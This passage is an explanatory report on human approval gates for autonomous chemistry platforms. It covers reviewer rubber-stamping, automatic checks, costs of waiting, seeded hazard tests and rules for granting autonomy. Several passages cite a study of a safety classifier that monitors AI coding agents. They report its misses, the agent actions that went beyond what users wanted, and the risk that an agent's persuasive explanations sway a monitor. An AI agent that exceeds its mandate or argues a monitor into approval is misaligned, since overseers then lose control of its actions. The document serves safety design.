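Decision times are more informative than approval rates if the lab compares them with the difficulty of each proposal. Suppose a chemist spends 40 seconds reviewing a reaction at 81 °C and 0.1 M, and the same time on a new oxidant in DMSO. That may be enough for the first, but nobody can check an unfamiliar oxidant for incompatibilities that quickly. A lab could plot review time against the approval tier or the number of differences from the nearest validated run, and look more closely if the line is flat.

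A long review doesn't prove that the chemist was careful, however. In an experiment by Dewis and colleagues, when people's minds had wandered, they took longer to decide that no target was present. The chemist may also have opened the proposal and then left to do something else.

Batch approvals are another warning sign. Between 17:00 on Friday and 9:00 on Monday, the toluene platform makes about 267 proposals, and the trigger would flag about 27 of them. If the chemist starts at 9:00 and approves all 27 by 9:10, each gets about 22 seconds. Before treating this as rubber-stamping, the lab should check whether the 27 amounted to one decision, since a set of nearly identical dilutions may need only one careful look.

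A text search can easily detect copied reasons for approval. "Similar to previous runs" is a poor reason to approve a proposal that was sent for human approval because no similar run exists. The reason should mention something specific to the proposal, such as the vial's pressure rating.

The most direct sign of rubber-stamping is a reviewer approving a seeded test, which is a proposal that the lab knows is hazardous, adds to the queue and blocks from running. Seeded tests show whether a reviewer catches hazards, without the lab having to wait for one of the nine real ones. The other signs can only show that a reviewer may not be looking carefully.

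### Sending fewer proposals to reviewers

Automatic handling of routine cases is the best supported of the usual remedies, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. In the tester study, an AI classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers judged. The testers approved 800 of those 937, and they blocked only six that the classifier allowed.

By these figures, an inattentive person also adds little to a good automatic check. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them, about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

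The main objection is that the classifier makes serious mistakes too. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic says the classifier is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Nobody has shown that a similar classifier can recognise chemical hazards this well, and a chemical accident can injure people as well as destroy data.

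Labs can start with simple rules that a chemist has checked. Suppose 600 of the 999 false alarms come from harmless dilutions, alternative names for listed reagents and one-degree changes that stay within the heat limits. Rules that pass these automatically would cut the reviews from 1,008 to 408, and about one in 45 of those would involve a real hazard.

The rules for what counts as routine should come from chemical evidence, not past approvals. Software that learns from a chemist who has been rubber-stamping will learn to approve nearly everything. Anthropic found a related weakness in its classifier, which sometimes treated permission for one action as permission for another.

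Anthropic's engineers also hide the agent's explanations from the classifier, because persuasive explanations could lead it to approve a bad action. The classifier performed worse when they included the explanations and the results of earlier commands. An automatic check in a lab could likewise evaluate the recipe without the AI planner's arguments for it.

A lab can also reduce reviews by making the trigger less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more hazards. In Anthropic's two-stage classifier, the fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real dangerous ones. Adding the slower second stage reduced wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

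A less sensitive trigger is worthwhile only if the reviewer improves enough to make up for the extra hazards the trigger misses. Suppose it flags only 1% of safe proposals but catches eight of the ten hazards instead of nine. The chemist then has about 108 proposals to review instead of 1,008. The lab stops more hazards overall only if the chemist's catch rate rises by more than an eighth, for example from 60% to above 67.5%. That seems achievable with about a tenth as many reviews, but the lab would have to test it.

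Tiered alerts avoid some of this loss because the software can record minor departures in a daily summary and pause only for serious ones. But removing unimportant warnings does not guarantee attention to the rest. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from a system whose designers had screened the alerts to limit unimportant ones, and doctors still accepted only 40%. The researchers sampled 496 overrides from the doctors who overrode most often and judged about a third inappropriate.

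Tiers also depend on correct data. The typing error that turned 150 kJ per mole into 15 would move a dangerous reaction into a lower tier, where reviewers expect no hazards. A lab that uses tiers should have someone check a random sample of the low-priority proposals.

### Improving each review

Asking for written reasons makes a decision easier to audit, but there is little evidence that it makes people more careful. At the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for overriding an alert was "Will monitor as recommended" (33% of overrides), while "Will adjust the dose as recommended" accounted for another 27.1%. These answers may be sincere, but a hurried doctor can also pick a stock answer from a menu just to dismiss the alert quickly.

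Changing the question people are asked might help them find rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that asked people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. They found rare targets as reliably as common ones, but when other researchers added a final yes-or-no decision, people again found rare targets less reliably.

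An approval gate has to end in a decision to approve or reject, but the form could first ask the chemist, "What is the most dangerous feature of this proposal?" The chemist might name the hazard and then dismiss it, but a colleague reading the record later could see what the chemist had noticed. Free-text answers take time, so a lab should require them only in the higher tiers.

Adding a second reviewer has had mixed results. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which using two readers reduced the rare-target problem and another in which it did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that having two people search together was one of several remedies that failed in experiments by Wolfe's group. Automation bias can affect teams too, and the second nurse in the children's hospital hardly ever checked independently.

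A second 15-minute review of all 1,008 proposals would take another 252 hours. It makes more sense to use a second reviewer only for the specialist tier, and to hide the first reviewer's decision until the second has decided.

Seeded tests can sometimes improve attention as well as measure it. Wolfe's group found only one remedy that worked, which was to insert short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback, but this also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues got a similar improvement without more false alarms by scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones, so a lab that seeded only overheating reactions might help its chemists spot overheating but not a missing cap. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read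 each image.

Support for rotating reviewers is only indirect. Testers in the Anthropic study did worse after many prompts, and participants in the other study missed more targets when their minds wandered, so a fresh reviewer should help. But neither study tested rotation, and even the testers who saw the dangerous command early usually approved it. The toluene platform's chemist would take between three and four working days to reach 50 reviews, with nights off, so the decline seen within a coding session may not apply there.

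Rotation can also lose expertise. A colleague who takes over for a week may miss a wrong yield or colour that a chemist who has followed the toluene reaction for a month might recognise. Short review sessions with breaks would keep that knowledge while giving the chemist some rest. In a lab with only one qualified reviewer, the only other way to provide relief is to send that person fewer proposals.

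## Waiting time and pressure to keep the platform running

The toluene platform's trigger flags about 10 proposals a day, at all hours, but its one chemist is at work for only 40 of the week's 168 hours. How much the wait matters depends mostly on what the platform does in the meantime. If it stops for every flag, it stands idle for more than two-thirds of the week, and the chemist knows that one click would restart it.

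### How long a proposal waits

The chemist is away for 16 hours on each of four weeknights, and for 64 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. A proposal flagged at a random time has a *g*/168 chance of falling in a gap of *g* hours, and then waits *g*/2 hours on average. Counting proposals flagged during a shift as no wait, the average over the week is

(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) ≈ 15 hours

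The weekend accounts for four-fifths of the waiting time. If someone cleared the queue at 9:00 on Saturday and Sunday, the average wait would fall to about 7 hours.

Now suppose every flag stops the whole platform. While it runs, it raises a flag every 2.4 hours on average. During a shift, each flag is followed by a 15-minute review, so the platform runs for 2.4 of every 2.65 hours, or about 36 of the 40 staffed hours. After the chemist leaves at 17:00, it runs until the next flag, on average another 2.4 hours, and then stays idle until the next shift. The five evenings add 12 hours. In total, the platform runs for 48 hours, or 29% of the week, and completes about 200 experiments instead of 700.

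This assumes that flags come at random and that the chemist starts each review immediately. Meetings and lunch would lower the figure.

Labs could measure how much throughput they lose to an approval gate instead of calculating it. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) proposes running the same tasks with a platform's automatic safety checks on and off to estimate their effect on throughput. It restricts the unchecked runs to simulation or a risk-assessed test set-up. A similar comparison for an approval gate would also have to include the time people take to respond.

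### How lost time changes the decision

A flag at 10:00 on Tuesday costs the stopped platform about one experiment. The same flag at 17:00 on Friday costs 267.

If the platform costs $1 million and lasts five years, its time costs about $23 an hour, and the Friday flag wastes about $1,460 of it. Without counting idle time, a $50 review with an 80% chance of preventing $100,000 of damage is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 1 in 1,600. Including the idle time raises that threshold to about 1 in 50. The reaction is no safer on Friday evening than on Tuesday morning, but a lab using this calculation would accept about 30 times as much risk on Friday before asking for a review.

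Even without doing this calculation, a chemist who gets a doubtful proposal at 16:45 on Friday will feel pressure to approve it, or to raise the temperature limit until Monday, so that a weekend's work isn't lost. The lab can remove most of this pressure by making sure that one unanswered proposal doesn't stop the others.

### Ways to keep the platform running

The table compares the main options for the toluene platform, again assuming 15-minute reviews. A parked proposal is one the software holds for review while other experiments continue.

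| Approach | Share of the week the platform runs | Average time to a decision | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for every flag | 29% | 6 hours, since an idle platform raises no more flags | Loses about 500 experiments a week |
| Park the proposal and run others | Nearly 100% | 17 hours, including time in the queue | The optimiser has to plan without the result |
| Outside shifts, run only the best proposals inside the envelope | Nearly 100% | About 15 minutes | Nights and weekends explore nothing new |
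| Park proposals and review them daily at 9:00 | Nearly 100% | 25 hours | Monday's batch of 30 takes 7.5 hours |
| Approve a region in advance | Nearly 100% | None inside the region | One mistake covers every experiment in the region |
| Stop, but have an on-call reviewer answer within an hour | 75% | An hour or less | Wakes someone two or three times a night |

Parking is the best default. It costs almost no equipment time, and it lets the chemist refuse a proposal without stopping anything else.

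Reviewing parked proposals in one daily batch makes them wait longer, but it gives the chemist a block of uninterrupted time and puts similar proposals side by side. Even if nine of Monday's 30 proposals are nearly identical, the other 21 need separate attention, which is hard to sustain for a whole day. A short session on Saturday or Sunday would help more than asking the chemist to work faster on Monday.

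Advance approval suits work that the lab can predict. Berkeley Lab already requires a review and management approval before work begins, and visiting users of its Advanced Light Source have an Experiment Safety Sheet for this purpose. On the toluene platform, the chemist could have the optimiser list its current top 20 proposals outside the envelope on Friday morning. If most fall in one small region, the chemist or the specialist can assess that region while there is still time to order a test or refuse. The approval then works like approval for a campaign, but covers only the weekend.

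### How an optimiser handles parked proposals

If the optimiser has no record of a proposal that was put on hold or refused, it will probably suggest the same experiment again. Over a weekend, near-copies of it could fill the queue.

Labs that run several experiments in parallel already have a remedy for this, since their optimisers also have to choose new experiments before earlier ones finish. The software enters a temporary result for each unfinished experiment and replaces it when the real one arrives. *Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) describes two common versions. The "Kriging believer" enters the model's predicted yield, while the "constant liar" enters the same value every time. A simpler alternative is to penalise any new proposal close to one already chosen. *Pessimistic asynchronous sampling in high-cost Bayesian optimization* (2024) describes the temporary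 results as a buffer that changes as experiments start and finish.

The temporary value that the software enters for a parked proposal affects how many flags the reviewer gets. Suppose the best yield so far is 62%, and the model predicts 70% for the parked proposal at 92 °C and 0.4 M. If the software enters 70%, the neighbouring conditions look good too, and the optimiser may propose 94 °C next. If it enters 20%, the whole area looks poor, and the optimiser searches elsewhere until the chemist decides. A low value is therefore usually better for an approval gate, as long as the software removes it afterwards.

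The review *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a third method, used in a multi-laboratory project on organic laser materials. The optimiser drew plausible results for the unfinished experiments from its own model before ranking new candidates. Real demonstrations of optimisers that account for pending experiments are still less common than those of ordinary batches, according to the review.

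These methods assume that a result will eventually arrive, but a parked proposal may never run. If the proposal is refused, the software should delete the temporary result and exclude the refused conditions from the search, using a rule separate from the yield model. It should not record the refusal as a yield of zero. With the length scale of 0.3 used earlier, results at 92 °C and 80 °C have a correlation of 0.77, so a false zero at 92 °C would also greatly lower the predicted yield for the validated conditions at 80 °C.

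Temporary results must also stay out of the safety record. If the trigger measures the distance to the nearest past run and counts the parked proposal as a run, a new proposal at 93 °C will appear to be close to a safe past run, even though nobody has run the parked experiment.

### What delays and refusals do to the data

In *Search Strategies for Self-driving Laboratories with Pending Experiments*, Wen, Zeitler and Rupnow (2023) measured how delayed results affect an optimiser. They built a simulated lab from 177 real experiments on conductive coatings and held back each result until zero, one, three, five or seven further experiments had finished. They tracked the gap between the best result so far and the true optimum over 100 experiments, averaged over 30 trials. The gap grew as the delay increased. Three search strategies performed about equally well, and all beat random choice. On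 standard test problems, adding variables hurt performance more than adding delay.

While an experiment waits 17 hours for approval, the toluene platform finishes about 70 others, ten times the longest delay that Wen and colleagues tested. But their figures can't predict the resulting loss, because their simulation delayed every result and the gate delays one in ten.

The gate also delays only experiments under unfamiliar conditions, so their results arrive late or never, while results from familiar conditions arrive immediately. Suppose a campaign of 200 experiments starts at 17:00 on Friday. It finishes at 17:00 on Sunday, before the chemist has seen any of the proposals awaiting approval, and reports the best conditions inside the validated envelope as the best overall. If one of those proposals used an unlisted reagent such as TEMPO, the final ranking would omit that reagent.

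Refusals have a more lasting effect. If the chemist refuses everything above 90 °C, the data will never show whether the yield keeps rising there. Anyone who later trains a model on those data may mistake the gap for evidence that higher temperatures don't help.

A lab can reduce the distortion by reserving part of the campaign, perhaps 20 of the 200 experiments, for proposals that are approved late. It should also publish the list of parked and refused proposals with the campaign's results. Neither step justifies approving an experiment the chemist would otherwise refuse.

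Chemists can also steer the optimiser without making it wait. Snapp and Brown adjusted a self-driving lab's settings during a two-year campaign of more than 25,000 experiments, and stress that such changes need not slow the work. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024), a simulated expert compared three pairs of candidates in about 10% of rounds. This was enough to improve the search on every test problem when the optimiser used a standard Gaussian process, but feedback sometimes made the search worse when it used a neural network.

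A chemist could use the same method to reduce the number of flags by telling the optimiser which kinds of proposal are unlikely to be approved. This can't replace the approval gate, because the optimiser treats the feedback as a preference to weigh against yield and may still propose a dangerous experiment.

### Samples that spoil and reactions that cannot stop

Parking an experiment is harmless only before its reagents leave their bottles. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes how samples changed while they waited in a self-driving battery chemistry lab at Argonne National Laboratory. Air got into vials through punctured seals. It also passed through the film over a well plate and bleached the solutions from the top down. In another test, solvent condensed on the seal within two hours and distorted the optical measurements.

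Waiting can also damage the container. One solvent attacked a polystyrene plate almost immediately, while others, including a common battery solvent, did so over ten days. A plate that survives a two-hour reaction may leak if it sits on the robot for a 64-hour weekend. The validated envelope should include the longest time a mixture may wait in its container, and the trigger should check this limit.

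The safest time to wait is between experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) includes an example in which the optimiser did not return its next suggestion within 240 seconds. The software submitted no further experiment, paused the campaign and saved its records. The equipment had completed 18 runs and was idle, ready for the next. The pause delayed the campaign, but no reaction was under way.

A sequence of reactions needs more planning. Suppose a robot makes an unstable intermediate at −78 °C, and the next step uses an unlisted reagent. If the software checks one step at a time, it will flag the reagent only when the intermediate is already in the flask and can't safely wait until Monday for approval. The software should check the whole sequence before the robot starts. If a step depends on a measurement the robot has yet to make, the chemist should approve a range for that step in advance,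 along with a safe way to end the experiment if the measurement falls outside it.

For perishable samples, the review packet should include a deadline for the chemist's decision. If the chemist hasn't decided by then, the platform should dispose of the sample by the approved method and keep the proposal on hold. The lab loses a vial but can make a fresh one if the chemist approves later. Without this rule, the chemist would be under pressure to decide before the sample degrades, a deadline unrelated to whether the reaction is safe.

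### Night-time alerts at the A-Lab

An on-call rota is the obvious way to meet deadlines that fall at night, and some labs already depend on people answering alerts remotely. The A-Lab, run jointly by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes and tests new materials around the clock. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that work there halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, and that the robots can't always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the lab's cameras and try to fix the fault.

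These alerts concern equipment faults, not hazard approvals. A camera that shows a jammed rack can't show whether a mixture will decompose at 120 °C. The student who knows how to free the rack may lack both the training and the authority to approve a new reaction. The A-Lab's arrangement is evidence that a lab can get someone to respond at night, but not that the person can judge an unfamiliar hazard well at 3:00 a.m.

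Remote help may be more useful for making a half-finished experiment safe. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), operators used a hand controller and a camera to fix three staged faults with a robot arm. They finished an interrupted vial transfer, replaced a missing vial holder and picked up a dropped vial. The study was small and exploratory. In a separate aiming task, operators without a guide path concentrated more on the target and tolerated more risk. This is a reason to give an on-call person a prepared procedure.

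An on-call person should therefore have more authority to stop work than to approve it. They could refuse a proposal, stop a feed or carry out the approved safe ending at any hour, but a new reagent or a reaction in the specialist's tier would wait for the next shift. This also reduces the number of alerts, because nobody needs to be woken for a proposal that is on hold and involves nothing perishable.

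### Deadlines, money and supervisors

Academic chemists worked under time pressure long before they had platforms to keep running. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) quotes a student as saying "time is thesis," meaning that the more researchers produce, the sooner they graduate. Students also depend on their supervisors for grant money and education, which makes it harder to report a hazard or a shortcut. Supervisors are under pressure too, because universities often prioritize funding and publications when deciding on promotion, salary and space.

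Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports on an international survey of about 2,400 scientists. They named "time and hassle" and "apathy" as the biggest barriers to better safety, and almost a fifth said safety rules had reduced their productivity. Among junior scientists, 12% said safety took precedence over all other lab priorities, compared with 36% of senior ones. This gap could mean that supervisors care more about safety, or that they don't see which priorities their students actually work under. The survey did not use a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

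Ménard and Trant (2020), in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research*, report that many commentators consider supervisors' attitudes the main obstacle to better safety programmes. They also write that, before a research assistant died after a fire at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2008, the university's safety officers knew that researchers wore protective equipment inconsistently but had no power to impose sanctions.

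Industrial labs may do somewhat better. In one study that Ménard and Trant cite, 43% of industrial researchers said they assessed risks before an experiment, compared with 18% in universities. But companies also take risks to save time. *Safe Science* quotes an investigation of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout, which found that managers had not made sure that measures to save time and money left the overall risk unchanged. An oil well is very different from a laboratory, but in both, people deciding whether to wait must weigh a certain and immediate loss against an accident that will probably not happen.

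Self-driving labs can also require a lot of manual work. Robertson and colleagues had to obtain about 150 chemicals and remove the dissolved air from them by hand, on what they call a "punishing weekly schedule". They warn that partial automation can leave people with more low-skilled work and fatigue. A reviewer who refused an experiment on Thursday in a lab like this could waste days of a colleague's preparation, and would probably have to tell that colleague in person.

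None of these sources measured whether a deadline makes a chemist more likely to approve a dangerous proposal. Ménard and Trant found no research on whether situational factors, such as working late at night, contribute to laboratory accidents. The same pressures can reasonably be expected at an approval gate, but their size is unknown.

### Who should be able to refuse

Many institutions already let people stop work they believe is dangerous without first proving the danger. Berkeley Lab (2025) gives every employee, contractor and affiliate the right and responsibility to stop work without fear of retaliation. Work resumes only when the responsible division and the safety staff agree. NIST, the U.S. standards agency, lets its staff refuse an assigned task that they reasonably believe is unsafe.

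The University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Policy* (2026) requires everyone, including students, to suspend their own work if they believe it could cause harm, and requires faculty and staff to stop any activity that presents an immediate danger. Before the work restarts, the lab director, a safety committee and the safety office must confirm that controls are in place. If people disagree about whether to stop, the head of the safety office decides.

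An approval gate should follow the same pattern, in which many people can refuse and few can approve. Anyone who works with the toluene platform should be able to put a proposal on hold, and the authorised chemist or specialist can then release it. The supervisor who wants the result should not be able to overrule a refusal. If the supervisor disagrees, the safety office should decide, using the same packet and any new test data.

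At least one approver should have no stake in the platform's output. Companies with a separate process-safety department already have such a person. Two university research groups could review each other's higher-tier proposals, since neither group's members depend on the other's platform for their degrees or salaries. A chemist from another group may know the reaction less well, so the platform's own chemist should still explain the proposal.

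The lab also has to decide who pays for the delay. *Safe Science* points out that charging safety glasses and waste disposal to a research grant encourages people to take shortcuts. Charging idle platform time to the group whose proposal is under review would have the same effect. A facility can instead spread the expected cost of reviews across all its users, as it does with maintenance costs.

Funders can also help. Their money gives them some control over researchers, as the CSB pointed out in the Texas Tech case. A funder that counts completed experiments could accept parked and refused proposals as a normal part of the work, so that a lab doesn't appear to be failing when it has been cautious for a month.

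Protecting reviewers from the consequences of delay may lead them to refuse too many proposals or answer too slowly. A specialist who loses nothing when the platform stands idle has little reason to review a difficult proposal promptly. The lab can address this by requiring a specific reason for each refusal, letting the chemist appeal with new data, and setting a target for response time. The target should cover the time to any decision, including a refusal or a request for data, and the lab should not set a target for the number of approvals.

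## Testing the gate and changing its limits

To find out whether the gate stops dangerous experiments, a lab has to test it with proposals whose hazards are already known. Neither a response-time target nor the approval rate shows this, because the target covers only speed and nearly every proposal at the gate is safe. The lab can start by testing the trigger, which takes none of the reviewers' time.

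### Replaying past incidents

The lab rewrites each past incident or near miss as a proposal and runs it through the trigger with the robot disconnected. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* calls this a dry run, in which the software repeats only the format and safety checks. A lab with a new platform has few incidents of its own, so it can use incidents from other labs, such as the 10-gram batch at Texas Tech.

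Each proposal should contain only what the lab would have known beforehand. For example, if the lab replays the Optima Belle dryer explosion using the TD24 of 49 °C, which became known only afterwards, the trigger rejects the planned 100 to 130 °C. But the document the staff had at the time listed decomposition at 240 °C. Subtracting the 100 K safety margin gives a limit of 140 °C, so the plan passes the decomposition check. Replaying the explosion with that figure exposes a weakness in the trigger, which accepts a decomposition temperature regardless of how it was measured.

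Radiotherapy researchers have used past incidents in a similar way. *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* scored which routine checks could have detected each incident. A physicist's review of the plan before treatment could have detected 63%, and no other check could have detected as many as half. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not help. A lab could score its trigger, hard limits, interlocks and reviewers in the same way to find incidents that none of them would have stopped.

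The test set also needs harmless proposals, because otherwise a trigger that flags everything will get a perfect score. *EAST* (2026), a study of simulated robots, paired 1,600 runs containing a deliberate fault with 1,600 fault-free runs. None of the fault-free runs produced a false safety report. Of the faulty runs, 699 broke a safety rule, 531 encountered the intended danger without breaking a rule, and the other 370 did neither. Because a planted fault doesn't always create the intended danger, a second chemist should confirm that each test proposal meant to be hazardous actually is.

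If chemists adjust the trigger until it catches every incident in the set, its success on that set is weak evidence that it will catch the next one. The lab should keep some incidents out of this tuning and use them for a final test.

### Seeded tests for reviewers

The best precedents for planting known hazards in a review queue come from radiotherapy, where specialists check treatment plans that software has increasingly written.

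In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped radiation treatment plans with simulated errors into a department's weekly review meetings. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* notes that the time spent on a plan and its position in the meeting may have affected the result. A lab should therefore spread its seeded tests over the day, including the end of Monday's long queue.

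Harmless controls matter here too, because a reviewer who objects to nearly everything can get a perfect score if only caught errors count. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (2026), Court, Douglas and colleagues gave five physicists 20 automated plans, five of which contained deliberate errors. The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and raised no false alarms about doses. They did much worse on margins, the extra tissue treated around a tumour to allow for movement. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught them all but, judging by their false-alarm rates, also flagged about 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins.

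The test should score the decision the reviewer records, not what they noticed. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one radiation therapist pointed out every planted error aloud and understood the risks, then got distracted and approved all the scans. For a chemical proposal, refusing it or requesting relevant data counts as catching the hazard. Amending the proposal counts only if the change removes the hazard.

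### Blocking execution

A seeded proposal must not run even if the reviewer approves it and part of the gate fails. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a suitable design for AI agents, in which only one small program holds the credential for an irreversible action. That program acts only if it finds a valid approval record that matches the action exactly.

On the toluene platform, that program would hold the only key to the robot. The test software would sign its approvals with a different key, which the program would reject. As a second barrier, the robot's controller could keep a list of seeded recipes and refuse to run them, in case somebody copies one into a new proposal. The lab should check both barriers with a harmless recipe, such as stirring water, before it seeds anything dangerous.

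Hospital pharmacies have a simpler version of this protection. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* used 40 errors planted in the medication records of test patients, so no real patient could receive the wrong drug. A lab can assign seeded proposals to a simulated robot, as long as the reviewer's screen looks the same as it does for real experiments.

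The software should tell the reviewer that a proposal was seeded as a test as soon as they decide on it. Otherwise, a chemist who approved the recipe might try it by hand. The software should also keep seeded proposals out of the optimiser's data and the record of safe runs.

### Realistic tests and reviewers' trust

Airports have long used seeded tests. Their X-ray machines project images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of passengers' bags, and in the European Union, screeners who miss too many must retrain. But Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners considered 34% of these images visibly artificial or unrealistic. Some showed a gun in plain view on a small purse. If screeners recognise the tests, their scores overstate how well they find real weapons.

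A seeded test is better if it starts with a real proposal and changes one detail, such as the stirring speed, the cap or the grade of solvent. A chemist would be suspicious of a sudden request for an explosive from the toluene optimiser.

Secret testing can damage trust. *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* lists anger, lower morale and fear of dismissal as possible effects of sending staff fake scam e-mails. Some staff may also stop responding to genuine messages in case they are tests. Similarly, a chemist at an approval gate might refuse anything unusual to protect their score. More dangerously, they could approve a doubtful proposal because they assume it is a test and can't run.

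The lab should therefore tell reviewers that it uses seeded tests, without saying when, and instruct them to treat every proposal as real. It should use the results to improve the packet and the workload before it questions anyone's competence. If managers use the scores in performance reviews, reviewers will probably refuse more proposals and discuss mistakes less openly.

Open training avoids most of these problems. *Simulated Error Training for the Physics Plan and Chart Review*, by Johnson, Schubert and colleagues, recommends practice with simulated errors because a physicist may check several plans before encountering a significant problem. But people who know they are practising may be more careful than usual, so training can't replace hidden tests as a measure of everyday performance.

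### Unflagged proposals and approved runs

Seeded tests in the review queue cannot reveal hazardous proposals that the trigger never sends there. To find those, someone has to examine a sample of the proposals that ran automatically.

In the earlier example of 10,000 proposals, the trigger flagged 1,008 and let 8,992 run, one of which was dangerous. A chemist who examined 300 of those 8,992 at random would have about a 3% chance of seeing the dangerous one. If the chemist found no hazards in the sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged proposals were dangerous. The trigger could still have missed nearly 90 hazards, ten times as many as it caught.

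The lab should therefore draw most of the sample from cases where it expects mistakes, such as proposals just inside a limit or reagent pairs approved as a class. It should choose the rest at random, because targeted sampling finds only the kinds of mistake it already expects.

The last part of the programme compares approved runs with their outcomes. Suppose the chemist approved 75 °C and 0.30 M, assuming the reaction was slow and would warm the vial by only 1 or 2 °C. If the probe recorded a rise of 15 °C, the reaction released its heat much faster than expected. Even though nothing broke, the lab should treat the run as a near miss and correct the calculation before approving a more concentrated mixture. *Safe-SDL* similarly recommends restricting operations when predictions and measurements keep disagreeing, until someone finds out whether the model or the sensor is wrong.

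Refused experiments aren't run, so the lab has no outcomes to check those decisions against. It can send a few of the refused mixtures for calorimetry to find out whether its reviewers are too cautious.

### Five measures

| Measure | Definition | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger miss rate | Share of hazardous proposals that the trigger does not flag | Incident replay and samples of unflagged proposals |
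| Reviewer catch rate | Share of hazardous proposals at the gate that the reviewer stops or makes safe | Seeded tests |
| False-alarm rate | Share of safe proposals that the trigger flags | Harmless controls and approved runs |
| Decision time | Time from opening the packet to deciding, excluding time in the queue | Gate software |
| Near-miss rate | Runs per thousand that departed from the predicted temperature or pressure without causing harm | Sensor records |

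The share of hazardous experiments the gate stops depends on both the trigger's miss rate and the reviewer's catch rate. If the trigger misses 10% of hazardous experiments and the reviewer catches 85% of those it flags, the gate stops 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5% of them, and almost one in four still runs.

*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes similar measures and adds the time from a failure to a safe state, which tests the interlocks more than the gate. It also warns against judging a lab by its lack of accidents without considering how many hazards it faced and stopped. A platform that repeated one mild reaction 1,000 times without an accident may never have proposed an experiment that the gate needed to catch.

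### How much a test result proves

If a reviewer catches 17 of 20 seeded hazards, the catch rate is 85%, but with so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The reviewer cuts the risk from proposals at the gate by a factor of 2.6 at the lower end and about 30 at the upper end. A lab therefore can't tell from this test whether its reviewer achieves the tenfold reduction that process engineers often assume for a human response.

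With 85 catches in 100 tests, the interval narrows to about 76% to 91%. At 15 minutes each, 100 tests would take 25 hours of the reviewer's time. If the next set of 20 produced only 14 catches, the drop from 85% to 70% could easily be chance. The lab can learn more from the misses than from the catch rate. If three misses all involve a missing cap, that suggests a gap in the packet, whatever the overall rate.

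The 3/*n* rule for records without incidents comes from a short calculation. If each run has a chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is about 1%. The toluene platform could complete those runs in three days at 100 runs a day, but a 1% rate would still mean an average of one incident a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, or about 4,700 runs if one incident occurs.

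The formula also assumes that the runs resemble the ones the lab wants to allow. Three thousand runs at 50 °C and 0.1 M provide little evidence about runs at 80 °C and 0.5 M.

### Safe-SDL's rule for more autonomy

*Safe-SDL* suggests that a lab can move from Level 2, where a person watches continuously, to Level 3, where the person is only on standby, after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. It says this history should be enough to validate safety claims statistically.

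Hundreds of operations can support a modest claim, such as an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harmful proposals. If a review costs $50 and catches 80% of harmful proposals, that bound justifies dropping the review only when an accident would cost less than about $6,250. The review could then be dropped for experiments that risk only ruined vials or perhaps a broken heater, but not for those that could destroy a $100,000 platform, and certainly not for those that could injure someone.

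The history from Level 2 also reflects interventions by the person watching. If a chemist stopped three reactions from overheating during 300 runs, the lab had no accidents, but it would probably have had some without the chemist. Before it moves to Level 3, the lab should count every such intervention as a failure of the automatic system.

The rest of the rule is stronger. After a safety incident or a breach of a limit, the lab automatically returns to a lower level of autonomy, and it can advance again only after someone has found the cause and verified the correction. A lab could improve the rule for advancing by setting a maximum incident rate for each tier, calculating how many runs are needed to demonstrate that rate, and requiring the system to stop a minimum number of seeded hazards.

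### When a run should widen the envelope

An approval covers only one experiment, so a chemist should decide separately, after the run, whether to extend the validated envelope. Before extending it, the chemist should confirm that the sensors recorded the whole reaction, that the temperature and pressure stayed within the predicted range, and that a repeat gave the same result. The lab also needs decomposition data that apply to the new conditions.

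An approval should be limited to one use only if it depended on something the platform won't reproduce. For example, the chemist may have stood beside the robot, used a stronger vial or tested the solvent for peroxides that morning.

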